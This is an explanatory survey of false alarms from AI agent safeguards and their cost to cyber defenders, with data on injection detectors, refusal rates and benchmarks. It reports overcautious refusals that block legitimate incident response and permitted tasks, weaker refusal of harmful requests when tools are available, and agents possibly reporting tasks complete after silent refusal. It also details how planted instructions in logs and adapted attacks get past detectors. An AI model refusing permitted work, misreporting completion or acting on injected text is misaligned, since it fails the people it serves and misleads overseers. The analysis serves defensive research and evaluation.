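# False alarms on tool outputs in AI agents, and whether AI refusals burden cyber defenders more than attackers

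## How agents are guarded and what a false alarm is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool, reads what the tool returns and chooses its next action. The tool may open a file, search the web, query a database or run a command, and the text it returns is called a tool output. Companies that offer agents add safeguards because some users ask for help with crimes such as breaking into computers, and because strangers have planted instructions in some of the text that agents read. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when a safeguard stops harmless content or a legitimate request.

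These safeguards are difficult to apply in computer security because defenders routinely handle traces of attacks. This raises two questions: how often do safeguards stop harmless work, particularly because of what a tool returned, and do these stoppages hinder defenders more than attackers, who can switch to models that do not refuse? The error rate alone does not answer the second question, because even rare errors may fall almost entirely on one group of users, while frequent errors may do little damage if users can quickly and easily try again.

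### One task, step by step

Suppose a security engineer asks an agent to read a web server's log, list the commands an intruder ran overnight, and name the accounts the company should lock.

The program that runs the agent first sends this request to the language model, where two safeguards can intervene. One is trained refusal, in which the model declines because of its safety training. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), by OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trains its models to refuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company can also make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

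The other safeguard at this point is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several designs: an older one with separate classifiers for the request and the answer, a newer one with a single classifier that judges the whole exchange, and two-stage versions that run a first check before a heavier second one.

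When a classifier flags a request, the user may still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An OpenAI help page about its GPT-5.6 models describes an extra check that holds the answer back, then either releases it or replaces it with a notice that the content can't be shown. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI can also run extra checks on every request from it, whatever the subject, so an engineer who has handled incidents all week could wait longer for help with a spreadsheet.

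Suppose both safeguards let the request through. The model calls a file-reading tool, which returns the log. A web server's log records what visitors send to the server, so the intruder has in effect written part of the file. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read for another person. The intruder could have planted a line instructing the agent to forward a password file, and a language model cannot distinguish instructions from data by position alone.

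The third safeguard, the injection detector, is a small classifier that screens tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector scores every output. If it flags one, the system either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the model or the agent. The alternatives are to train the model to ignore instructions in data or to keep untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions, and both take more work.

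If the log passes, the program sends the conversation so far, including the log, back to the model to decide the next step. Trained refusal and the safety classifier then apply a second time. The engineer's request was a couple of plain sentences, but the new input also contains the intruder's commands, which remain there at each later step unless the program removes them. A task that looked innocent at the start can therefore stop halfway because of what a tool returned.

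The meaning of any published figure depends on which safeguard fired. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's resistance to misuse without the classifiers the company runs in production. Such a test can measure trained refusal, but if the model answers a request in the test, a classifier may still block the same request from a paying customer.

### Misread content and misjudged task

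A safeguard can go wrong in two ways, and the difference decides who suffers.

The first way a detector can raise a false alarm is by misreading the content. Liu describes a user who asks a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gives this record a score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a system that drops flagged outputs fails the task even though there was no attack. Raising the alarm threshold would hardly help with a score that high.

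The engineer's log does contain an attack. A safeguard that flags it correctly recognises the intruder's commands but misjudges the task, because the person who submitted them is investigating the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reports that hosted models blocked the company's analysis of a real intrusion because their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

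Misread content can affect anyone who uses an agent, and better detectors should make it rarer. Misjudged tasks mainly affect defenders, since few other people have an honest reason to give an agent malware samples, exploit payloads or an intruder's commands (attack artefacts). Better detection alone will not fix this second error and could make it more common, because a perfect detector would detect every artefact in the defender's files. The safeguard lacks information about who is asking and with whose permission, which the text does not contain.

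The two errors are harder to tell apart if the intruder really did plant an instruction in the log. The injection detector is then right to flag it, because the instruction is a real danger to the engineer's agent, but she still needs to know what it said. Dropping the output protects the agent but removes evidence, so stopping for human review serves her better than silently deleting the output.

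### Error rates when attacks are rare

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of malicious items it flags. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and this depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector.

In an invented example, an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, 10 of which are malicious. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

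| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious outputs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Of about 108 alarms, 8 are correct, a precision of about 7%. On a test set of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless items, the same detector raises 4,000 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of nearly 99%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for even half of its alarms to be correct in the first setting.

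A detector scores each tool output and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold, which whoever deploys the detector can set. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Liu compares detectors by how many attacks they catch when the false-positive rate is held at 1%. At the detectors' default thresholds, Liu finds false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs from zero to over 90%. Providers of safety classifiers face the same tradeoff. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

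For the user, the task is the unit that matters. Liu treats a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs, and the task block rate is the share of harmless tasks blocked this way. If a task involves twenty harmless outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the task has about an 18% chance of being blocked. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A tool that returns similar records each time will tend to trigger the detector every time or never, so some users may see no false alarms while others cannot finish a particular task at all.

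All of these rates depend on which tasks the testers label as harmless. If they label every log with attack commands as malicious, a blocked investigation of such a log is counted as a correct alarm, and the mistake doesn't appear in the statistics. To catch this error, testers have to label requests by their purpose. A test that measured only whether a model helps with risky requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark that covers security analysis, proof-of-concept code and requests for exploits, is designed to identify both help with risky requests and refusal of legitimate defensive ones.

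### Dual use, defenders and attackers

Many security tasks are dual use, meaning they serve defence and attack equally well. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's safeguards gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, which the owner does to repair them and an intruder does to choose a way in. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. Single questions have the same ambiguity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, gives the example of asking how a persistence mechanism, the trick by which malware survives a restart, works. An analyst who wants to remove the malware and a criminal who wants to write some would use the same words.

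Permission has to separate defenders from attackers. A defender is a person or organisation that does security work on systems it owns or has authority to protect. Incident responders, malware analysts and administrators who harden servers all qualify, as does a penetration tester the owner has hired to break in. An attacker is anyone who breaks into, damages or steals from systems without such authority. Anthropic draws a similar line when it writes that, in the riskier kinds of dual use, context separates legitimate from harmful work, including who is doing it and under what authorization.

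A provider sees only text, and anyone can type that they have authorization. Researchers disagree about how to handle this. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that current refusals block benign defensive work but let through malicious requests whose intent is disguised. It proposes rating each request on five properties: how much it contributes to an offensive action, how risky that action is, how much the answer would help defence, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex it is. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about intent and authorization instead. The first approach does not depend on believing the user, but it would serve a defender badly if her request were rare and looked dangerous. The second would serve her well if attackers could not fake whatever signal the model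 relies on.

Campbell and colleagues also make the argument behind the second question. They write that attackers can choose a model without safety training or fine-tune the refusals away, whereas defenders inside organisations will rely on safety-trained models. Their data contain only defenders' requests, so they infer the comparison with attackers rather than measure it. Their argument also leaves out that defenders can switch models if they have the hardware and the time to vet a replacement, and that attackers may lose something by switching too. A fair comparison has to consider burden, meaning the time, money and capability a person loses because a safeguard stopped a task, after using the best available workaround.

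### When nobody is there to rephrase

A person whose request is refused can reword it, explain the situation or do the job by hand. OpenAI's help page advises users to try again with a narrower scope and to leave out exploit details the defensive goal does not require. An agent working overnight may have no one to do this. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent either gets the help or fails silently, perhaps leaving a system exposed while reporting the task complete. They studied single exchanges between people and models, so they did not observe this failure, but it is plausible given how refusals pass through software.

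Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier's refusal arrives as a successful response labeled as a refusal. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss it, and refused requests in a batch are marked as succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal in the company's managed agents ends the turn and leaves the session idle. A trained refusal is harder for a program to detect because it is ordinary text with no refusal label, so a program that doesn't check the text could save the refusal as the incident report.

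Retrying the same request with the same model usually brings another refusal. According to the documentation, developers should remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal. For the engineer's agent, that turn may be the log she wants analysed.

Autonomous agents can retry a blocked request if the developer has set up fallback in advance, although Campbell and colleagues write that they cannot. Another model then takes over without human help, so the task continues at lower capability instead of being lost, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. With Anthropic's server-side version, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so much of an investigation may run at lower capability after one alarm. Any calls that the agent's tools make to other models need their own fallback. Only a safety classifier's block triggers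 the handover. If the model itself declines, the developer has to detect that and arrange the retry separately.

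## Injection detectors tested on harmless tool outputs

Misread content is easier to measure than misjudged tasks, but only if the tool outputs used for testing are certainly harmless. Many test sets don't meet this condition. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of a defence for agents that use tools, examined a sample of eight flagged items and found that one labelled harmless was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. The detector was right to flag it, but the scoring counted it as a false alarm.

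### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu avoids this problem with two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, where each task has a recorded list of the tool calls that solve it. Liu runs those calls in a clean copy of the simulated environment, without a language model, and saves what the tools return. The data contain no attacker's text, so any alarm on these outputs is false. AgentDojo's 97 tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, and they yield 339 outputs. τ-bench's 675 tasks, set at a retailer and an airline, yield 1,533.

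Liu also needed outputs that contain planted instructions, to measure how many attacks the detectors catch. AgentDojo has built-in places for such text, so Liu filled them, ran the same calls again and counted an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. Liu had first searched the outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages, and the search labelled every output carrying one common attack as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms. Since τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, Liu added instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

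The study tests fifteen detectors, mostly popular downloads from Hugging Face plus several 2026 models designed for agents, and two general-purpose language models used as judges. Each judge receives the user's request and one tool output, and classifies whether the output is meant to steer the assistant towards something beyond that request. Liu excluded two other detectors as unusable, one of which flagged plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

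### How much harmless work the detectors stop

The table gives Liu's results for nine of the detectors at their default thresholds.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
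| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

False-alarm rates for injection detectors vary too widely to give a single figure. The flagged outputs contain no instructions. A typical one is "Password updated.", which PIGuard scores as a certain attack.

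Detectors that flag too many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tend to do so on τ-bench as well. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some detectors still differ widely between them. Prismor's false alarm rate is seven times higher on τ-bench than on AgentDojo, while Prompt Guard 1's is nearly seven times lower.

An independent test supports the figure for ProtectAI v2. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a false-positive rate of 28.4% for a detector from the same company on clean AgentDojo outputs. In live tests under attack, the agent completed 64% of its users' tasks properly without any defence and 30% with this detector. False alarms account for only part of that loss, since the detector also removed outputs that did contain attacks and missed other attacks.

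A detector that raises no alarms on 339 harmless outputs could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.9%, and one that raises none on 1,533 could have a rate of about 0.2%. At either rate, false alarms would regularly interrupt an agent that reads thousands of outputs a day.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

The link between the two kinds of column in the table is simple if errors are independent. Suppose a detector flags each harmless output with probability *p*. A task with *n* outputs gets through only if all of them pass, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The task block rate is therefore:

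1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

AgentDojo's 339 outputs over 97 tasks give an average *n* of about 3.5. For ProtectAI v2, with *p* = 0.301, the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks will stop, and Liu measured 69.1%. PIGuard's *p* is almost the same, so the prediction is again about 71%, but Liu measured only 59.8%. The formula is least accurate for Prompt Guard 1, where it predicts 74% and Liu measured 53.6%.

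One reason for the gaps is that tasks differ in how many tool outputs they have. If half of them had one output and half had six, a detector with a 30% false-positive rate would block 59% of tasks, whereas calculating from the average of 3.5 outputs would give 71%. However, all three detectors screened the same tasks, so task length alone cannot explain why their results differ so much.

Most of that difference comes from clustering, where several alarms fall on the same task. In counts derived from Liu's percentages, ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs and blocked 67 tasks, PIGuard flagged 100 and blocked 58, and Prompt Guard 1 flagged 108 and blocked 52. Prompt Guard 1 raised the most alarms but blocked the fewest tasks because more of its alarms fell on tasks it had already blocked. With only 97 tasks, chance may also play a part. Liu's 95% interval for PIGuard runs from 51% to 70%, and its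 upper end is just below the prediction.

On τ-bench, where tasks average 2.3 outputs, the formula gives 92% for ProtectAI v2, while Liu measured 80.3%. The formula works best as a rough upper estimate and is most useful for planning longer tasks. If a detector's errors were independent, it would need a false-positive rate below about 0.26% to keep false alarms from stopping more than 5% of tasks with twenty outputs. Real agents probably also read more than in the replay, because they sometimes open the wrong file or repeat a search, whereas the recorded calls go straight to the solution.

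### Why tests on ordinary text mislead

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy on collections of prompts and documents. Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 passages of ordinary text from emails, web pages and software README files. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, so a team that had tested it on those would have expected very few false alarms on tool outputs. By contrast, Qualifire Sentinel, a 2025 detector, flagged 18.2% of the ordinary passages but less than 1% of the tool outputs on either benchmark.

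Layout is part of the reason. A tool usually returns a record with field names, brackets and short values, which looks little like prose. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate on the harmless ones fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes are easy to make, but a team that doesn't read the detector's documentation could miss them.

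Liu's broader explanation is that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. For example, PIGuard's published training data include 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers with and without planted instructions, and its false-positive rate on BIPIA's harmless items is 0.2%. The form of the inputs also seems to matter more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the cases with an attack it had been trained on and 55.8% of those with an attack it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool responses, did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and its training data.

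This explains missed attacks better than it explains false alarms. Only the developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for an outsider to check. Some results also do not fit the pattern. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 does not mention training on agents' inputs, but the detector raises hardly any false alarms. Sheltron's developers report such training, but Sheltron flags about one harmless AgentDojo output in ten. A team choosing a detector would learn more from running it on its own tools' outputs than from reading the developers' description.

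### What few false alarms cost in missed attacks

A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of attacks caught. The next table gives that share at Liu's 1% false-positive rate, with the threshold set separately for each detector and benchmark.

| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
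|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Raising the detection threshold is a poor way to reduce false alarms, as PIGuard's results show. At its default setting, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks and flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same set. With a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 1%, it catches almost none of the attacks.

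Even the best detectors miss many attacks. Horizon-Labs misses nearly a fifth of those in AgentDojo and most of those in BIPIA. The hardest attacks to detect ask the model to do an unrelated, innocent-looking task. Of the detectors and judges tested, only PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1 catch more than 20% of these. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Prompt Guard 2. When testers placed mildly worded instructions inside documents, the larger version missed 69% of them and the smaller version 97%, with high confidence in the wrong answer. All of Liu's attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more attacks past it.

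Liu also chooses each threshold on the same harmless items used for the test, which makes the detectors look better than they would in use, where a company has to choose the threshold in advance. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) set a filter in advance to quarantine at most 0.5% of clean search results, and it quarantined between 0.59% and 0.65% on new queries. The excess was small, but the new queries came from a collection they were already using. A threshold can work much less well on a different application. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a simple text filter on some AgentDojo applications and tested it on others. It flagged 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, but only 38% with the old threshold.

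Larger models can avoid the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks, but they cost more to run. Shi and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to find and remove planted instructions in AgentDojo outputs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each had a false-positive rate below 1% and missed fewer than 1% of the attacks. Much smaller models failed, with Qwen3-0.6B wrongly flagging 62.6% of clean outputs when it answered without reasoning first. The wording of the instructions also matters. Adding a definition of prompt injection to GPT-3.5's instructions cut its missed attacks from 60% to 16% but raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%.

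Liu's two judges, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, fell in between, flagging 4.4% and 5.4% of the harmless τ-bench outputs at the default threshold. The main drawback is that every tool output requires an extra call to a sizeable model, which small detectors are meant to avoid.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The records in AgentDojo and τ-bench are mostly bland, but security staff read a lot of text that looks like an attack. Tests built from such text give a better idea of the false alarms these staff might face.

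The best-known of these tests is NotInject, which Li and Liu published in *InjecGuard* (2024). It has 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words that are common in injections, such as "ignore". ProtectAI v2 flagged 43% of them and Prompt Guard 1 flagged 99%. To reduce such false alarms, Li and Liu tested their own detector on each item in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it mistook for attacks, and retrained it with harmless sentences containing them. The retrained detector, InjecGuard, flagged 13% of the NotInject sentences.

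In the replay study, InjecGuard gives the same scores as PIGuard. A detector designed not to overreact to single words therefore still flags "Password updated." as an attack. NotInject consists of sentences a user might type, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how a detector handles tool outputs.

More recent models raise fewer false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-positive rates between 0% and 4% for most of the general safety models it compares, though one, Granite, reaches 10.6% on sentences with three trigger words. Again, a model with a low false-positive rate can still miss attacks. In Li and Liu's comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 sentences but caught just 28% of the malicious inputs.

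Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested defences on documents that a system retrieves to answer a question. Their content filter alone flagged 8.2% of 500 harmless documents. The full defence, which also tells the model to treat documents as data and checks its answers, reduced this to 5.7%. Most of the false alarms came from text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation of system commands. An administrator's agent would read such documents all the time, so an average over several subjects probably understates the rate for technical users.

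Kale and Vishwanath built the most demanding comparison. They studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a tool output. According to their paper, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. For each attack in AgentDojo, they prepared three harmless versions of the same moment in the conversation: one without the planted text, one with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and one with an ordinary request to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the versions without planted text, 98% of those with the notice, and 90% of those with the request.

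These probes had looked nearly perfect on the standard test because AgentDojo's attacks arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. A baseline that used only seven numbers about position and length, and no data from the model, did almost as well. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean and look-alike examples to the training data, the three rates fell to 17%, 11% and 33%. The improvement carried over to new applications, but the retrained probes caught only 58% of the plain-text attacks in those applications, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

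A false alarm from a probe usually does less harm than one from the detectors in Liu's study, because the probe only sends the output to a slower second check. The false alarm stops the user's task only if the second check is wrong too. If 1% of outputs carried attacks, Kale and Vishwanath estimate that the standard probes would trigger about 315,000 second checks per million outputs, and the retrained ones about 74,000. At one second per check, that would take about 88 hours of computing for the standard probes and 21 for the retrained ones.

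Two studies of material similar to tool outputs suggest that security vocabulary can itself trigger false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files, which give coding agents instructions for particular jobs. Two scanners that match patterns of security-related words flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the files. SkillGate, which adds a judgement about what the text means, flagged 1.1%. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched web data for phrases typical of injections and confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as real. The harmless matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, which a defender might ask an agent to read.

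Screening tool descriptions, which agents read before choosing a tool, can also cause false alarms. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one method wrongly flagged 9.5% to 31.0% of 126 harmless tools, depending on the language model it used.

### Security logs and malware reports

Liu's benchmarks contain office, banking, shopping and travel records, and Liu warns that absolute rates will differ with real tool outputs. The difference could be large for a security team. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, attempted usernames and the text a browser sends to identify itself among the log fields that an attacker can write. A security log can therefore be full of commands and exploit code but contain no instructions to an AI. It can also contain text that an intruder planted to make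 a safeguard stop the investigation.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of how often injection detectors raise false alarms on malware reports, threat intelligence or the logs of real intrusions. The closest is a test on general system logs in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026). The filter, a language model with 14 billion parameters, is instructed to pass logs that describe a security event, such as a failed password for the root account, and to block logs that contain orders addressed to the AI. It raised one false alarm on 1,000 harmless lines from Linux, Apache, OpenSSH and Windows logs (0.1%), and caught 189 of 200 lines containing attacks.

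This result is encouraging because the filter's instructions draw the distinction that defenders need. It also suggests that a log format need not cause problems if the filter can use the meaning of the text. However, the test used single lines, and an agent investigating an intrusion might read a whole file, with many more chances for a false alarm. With one error in 1,000, the true rate could also still be about 0.5%. The filter and its companion checks raised the median response time from 0.3 seconds for the model alone to 14 seconds. Koutidis and colleagues consider that acceptable when a human approves each action, but too slow for uses such as checking logins.

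Other work on security data has concentrated on missed attacks. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) put a similar filter in front of a model that reads security alerts. They report that it stopped 18 of 20 alerts with planted instructions, but they give no false-positive rate for harmless alerts, even though the filter's instructions explicitly permit normal security questions and discussions of prompt injection. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless logs in each of their tests to catch defences that call everything malicious, but they published results only for the 120 malicious logs.

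Liu's method could fill this gap if someone recorded the tool calls of a sound investigation and replayed them. Labeling the outputs would take more care than in a simulated bank, because even a replay with no injections would return the intruder's commands. The tester would have to label an output harmless if it contains nothing meant to direct the agent, however hostile the text looks.

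## Whether models refuse more or less once tools are involved

A tool output that passes the injection detector goes back to the model, which can still refuse to continue. This refusal is harder to study than a detector's alarm, because the model processes the output together with the request, the available tools and the earlier session. Researchers have varied all of these, but seldom one at a time.

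### What earlier refusals do to later tasks

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested whether refusals early in a session lead an agent to refuse ordinary work later. They filled the conversation history with up to 20 harmful requests (such as sending all the user's money to a suspicious account), each followed by a short refusal. They then gave the agent a routine task, such as checking a balance or listing files. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows the share of routine tasks each model wrongly refused.

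| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

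On these figures, a single refused step would hardly affect the rest of a long investigation. It raises the refusal rate on later tasks by 2.4 percentage points for Gemma4-4B and by less than one point for every other model. The risk grows if the agent keeps retrying and every refusal stays in its history. If Llama-3.1-8B had an independent 14.8% chance of refusing each later task, it would get through ten more tasks without a refusal only about 20% of the time, compared with about 91% at the 0.9% rate that follows a single refusal. This is another reason to follow the providers' advice to remove a refused turn before continuing.

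An investigator might see some of the damage as the agent getting worse at its job rather than as refusal. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank, which tests whether a model makes the right tool calls, fell by 20 points.

The experiment only loosely resembles a real investigation. The earlier requests were harmful, and the researchers wrote the refusals. An investigator's history would contain false alarms on legitimate work, mixed with steps that succeeded. A false alarm might do more harm than a correct refusal, since it gives the model an example of refusing the kind of task that comes next, or the successful steps might offset its effect. Sun and colleagues tested neither possibility.

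The study's main finding is that agents handled more harmful requests safely after completing 20 routine tasks without refusals. The share handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on two tests of ordinary tool use barely changed. A long session therefore doesn't seem to make agents worse at ordinary work. It might still make them refuse legitimate requests that look harmful, such as a question about an exploit after hours of routine log reading, but the study included no requests of that kind.

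### Harmful requests with and without tools

Other studies find that models refuse less often when they have tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in plain conversation and with tools that could carry them out. The refusal rate fell in all eight. The smallest drop was from 93.5% to 78.0%, for Gemma-4-12B, and the largest was from 94.1% to 9.6%, for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the drop appeared when the models could see the tools but were still told to answer in writing. Telling the models to act as agents, without giving them tools, made little consistent difference.

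The researchers could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, so the models had not simply failed to recognise it. The refusal threshold was higher with tools, meaning that a request had to look more harmful before the model refused. The gap in refusals was widest for the requests that looked least harmful. Part of the overall drop may come from the scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues looked for tool calls when the models had tools and used another model to judge written answers when they didn't.

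*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) found a smaller effect in 11 models that can read images, including several leading commercial ones. The study paired harmful requests with pictures and let the models use tools such as zooming and text recognition. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools, by 5.7 points on average, from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. The effect may be smaller partly because these tools mostly helped the model examine a picture, while those in the other study could perform the harmful act.

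Takehi and colleagues suggest that the original request becomes less prominent as tool outputs pile up, and that the model shifts to describing what the tools returned. They found that repeating the request and picture just before the final answer reduced the failures, which supports this explanation. They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that refuses at once doesn't need to call another tool.

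The order of events may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that tool use makes agents safer. In the study by Sun and colleagues, agents finished their tool work before the harmful request arrived, whereas in the image study they called tools between the harmful request and the answer. The refusal rates with and without tools also come from requests with no earlier tasks, the condition in which Sun and colleagues found agents least safe. For example, Llama-3.1-8B handled only 5.7% of their harmful requests safely at the start of a session, close to the 9.6% it refused with tools in the other study.

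### Permitted tasks that look risky

Agents fail at a great deal of permitted work when it looks dangerous, even if tools make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) includes four versions of each workflow: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine, and an openly harmful one. The table gives results for the middle two versions, where how risky the task looks doesn't match whether it is permitted.

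| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" variant | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can fail a permitted task through incompetence as well as caution, so the first column does not give refusal rates. The uncensored Qwen variant completed 90.2% of the tasks, so lack of ability can hardly explain most of the standard version's failures. GPT-5.5's results also suggest caution rather than inability. When Yang and colleagues added a small model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before each action, completion rose from 28.7% to 57.8%, with no change on the routine-looking forbidden tasks. Across all four versions, however, the safety score fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

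*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates from long tool-using sessions. It pairs scenarios in which a user tries to get a prohibited action past the agent with "safe twins" in which policy allows the action. GPT-5.6 Sol refused or imposed needless restrictions in 6% of the safe twins, Claude Opus 4.6 in 16% and Mistral Large 3 in 32%. The two benchmarks used different models and scoring methods, but the choice of tasks probably also contributes to the difference, because Yang and colleagues deliberately made their permitted tasks look dangerous. An analyst who gives an agent malware to examine is also setting a permitted task that looks dangerous, although Yang and colleagues' benchmark covers many risks outside computer security as well.

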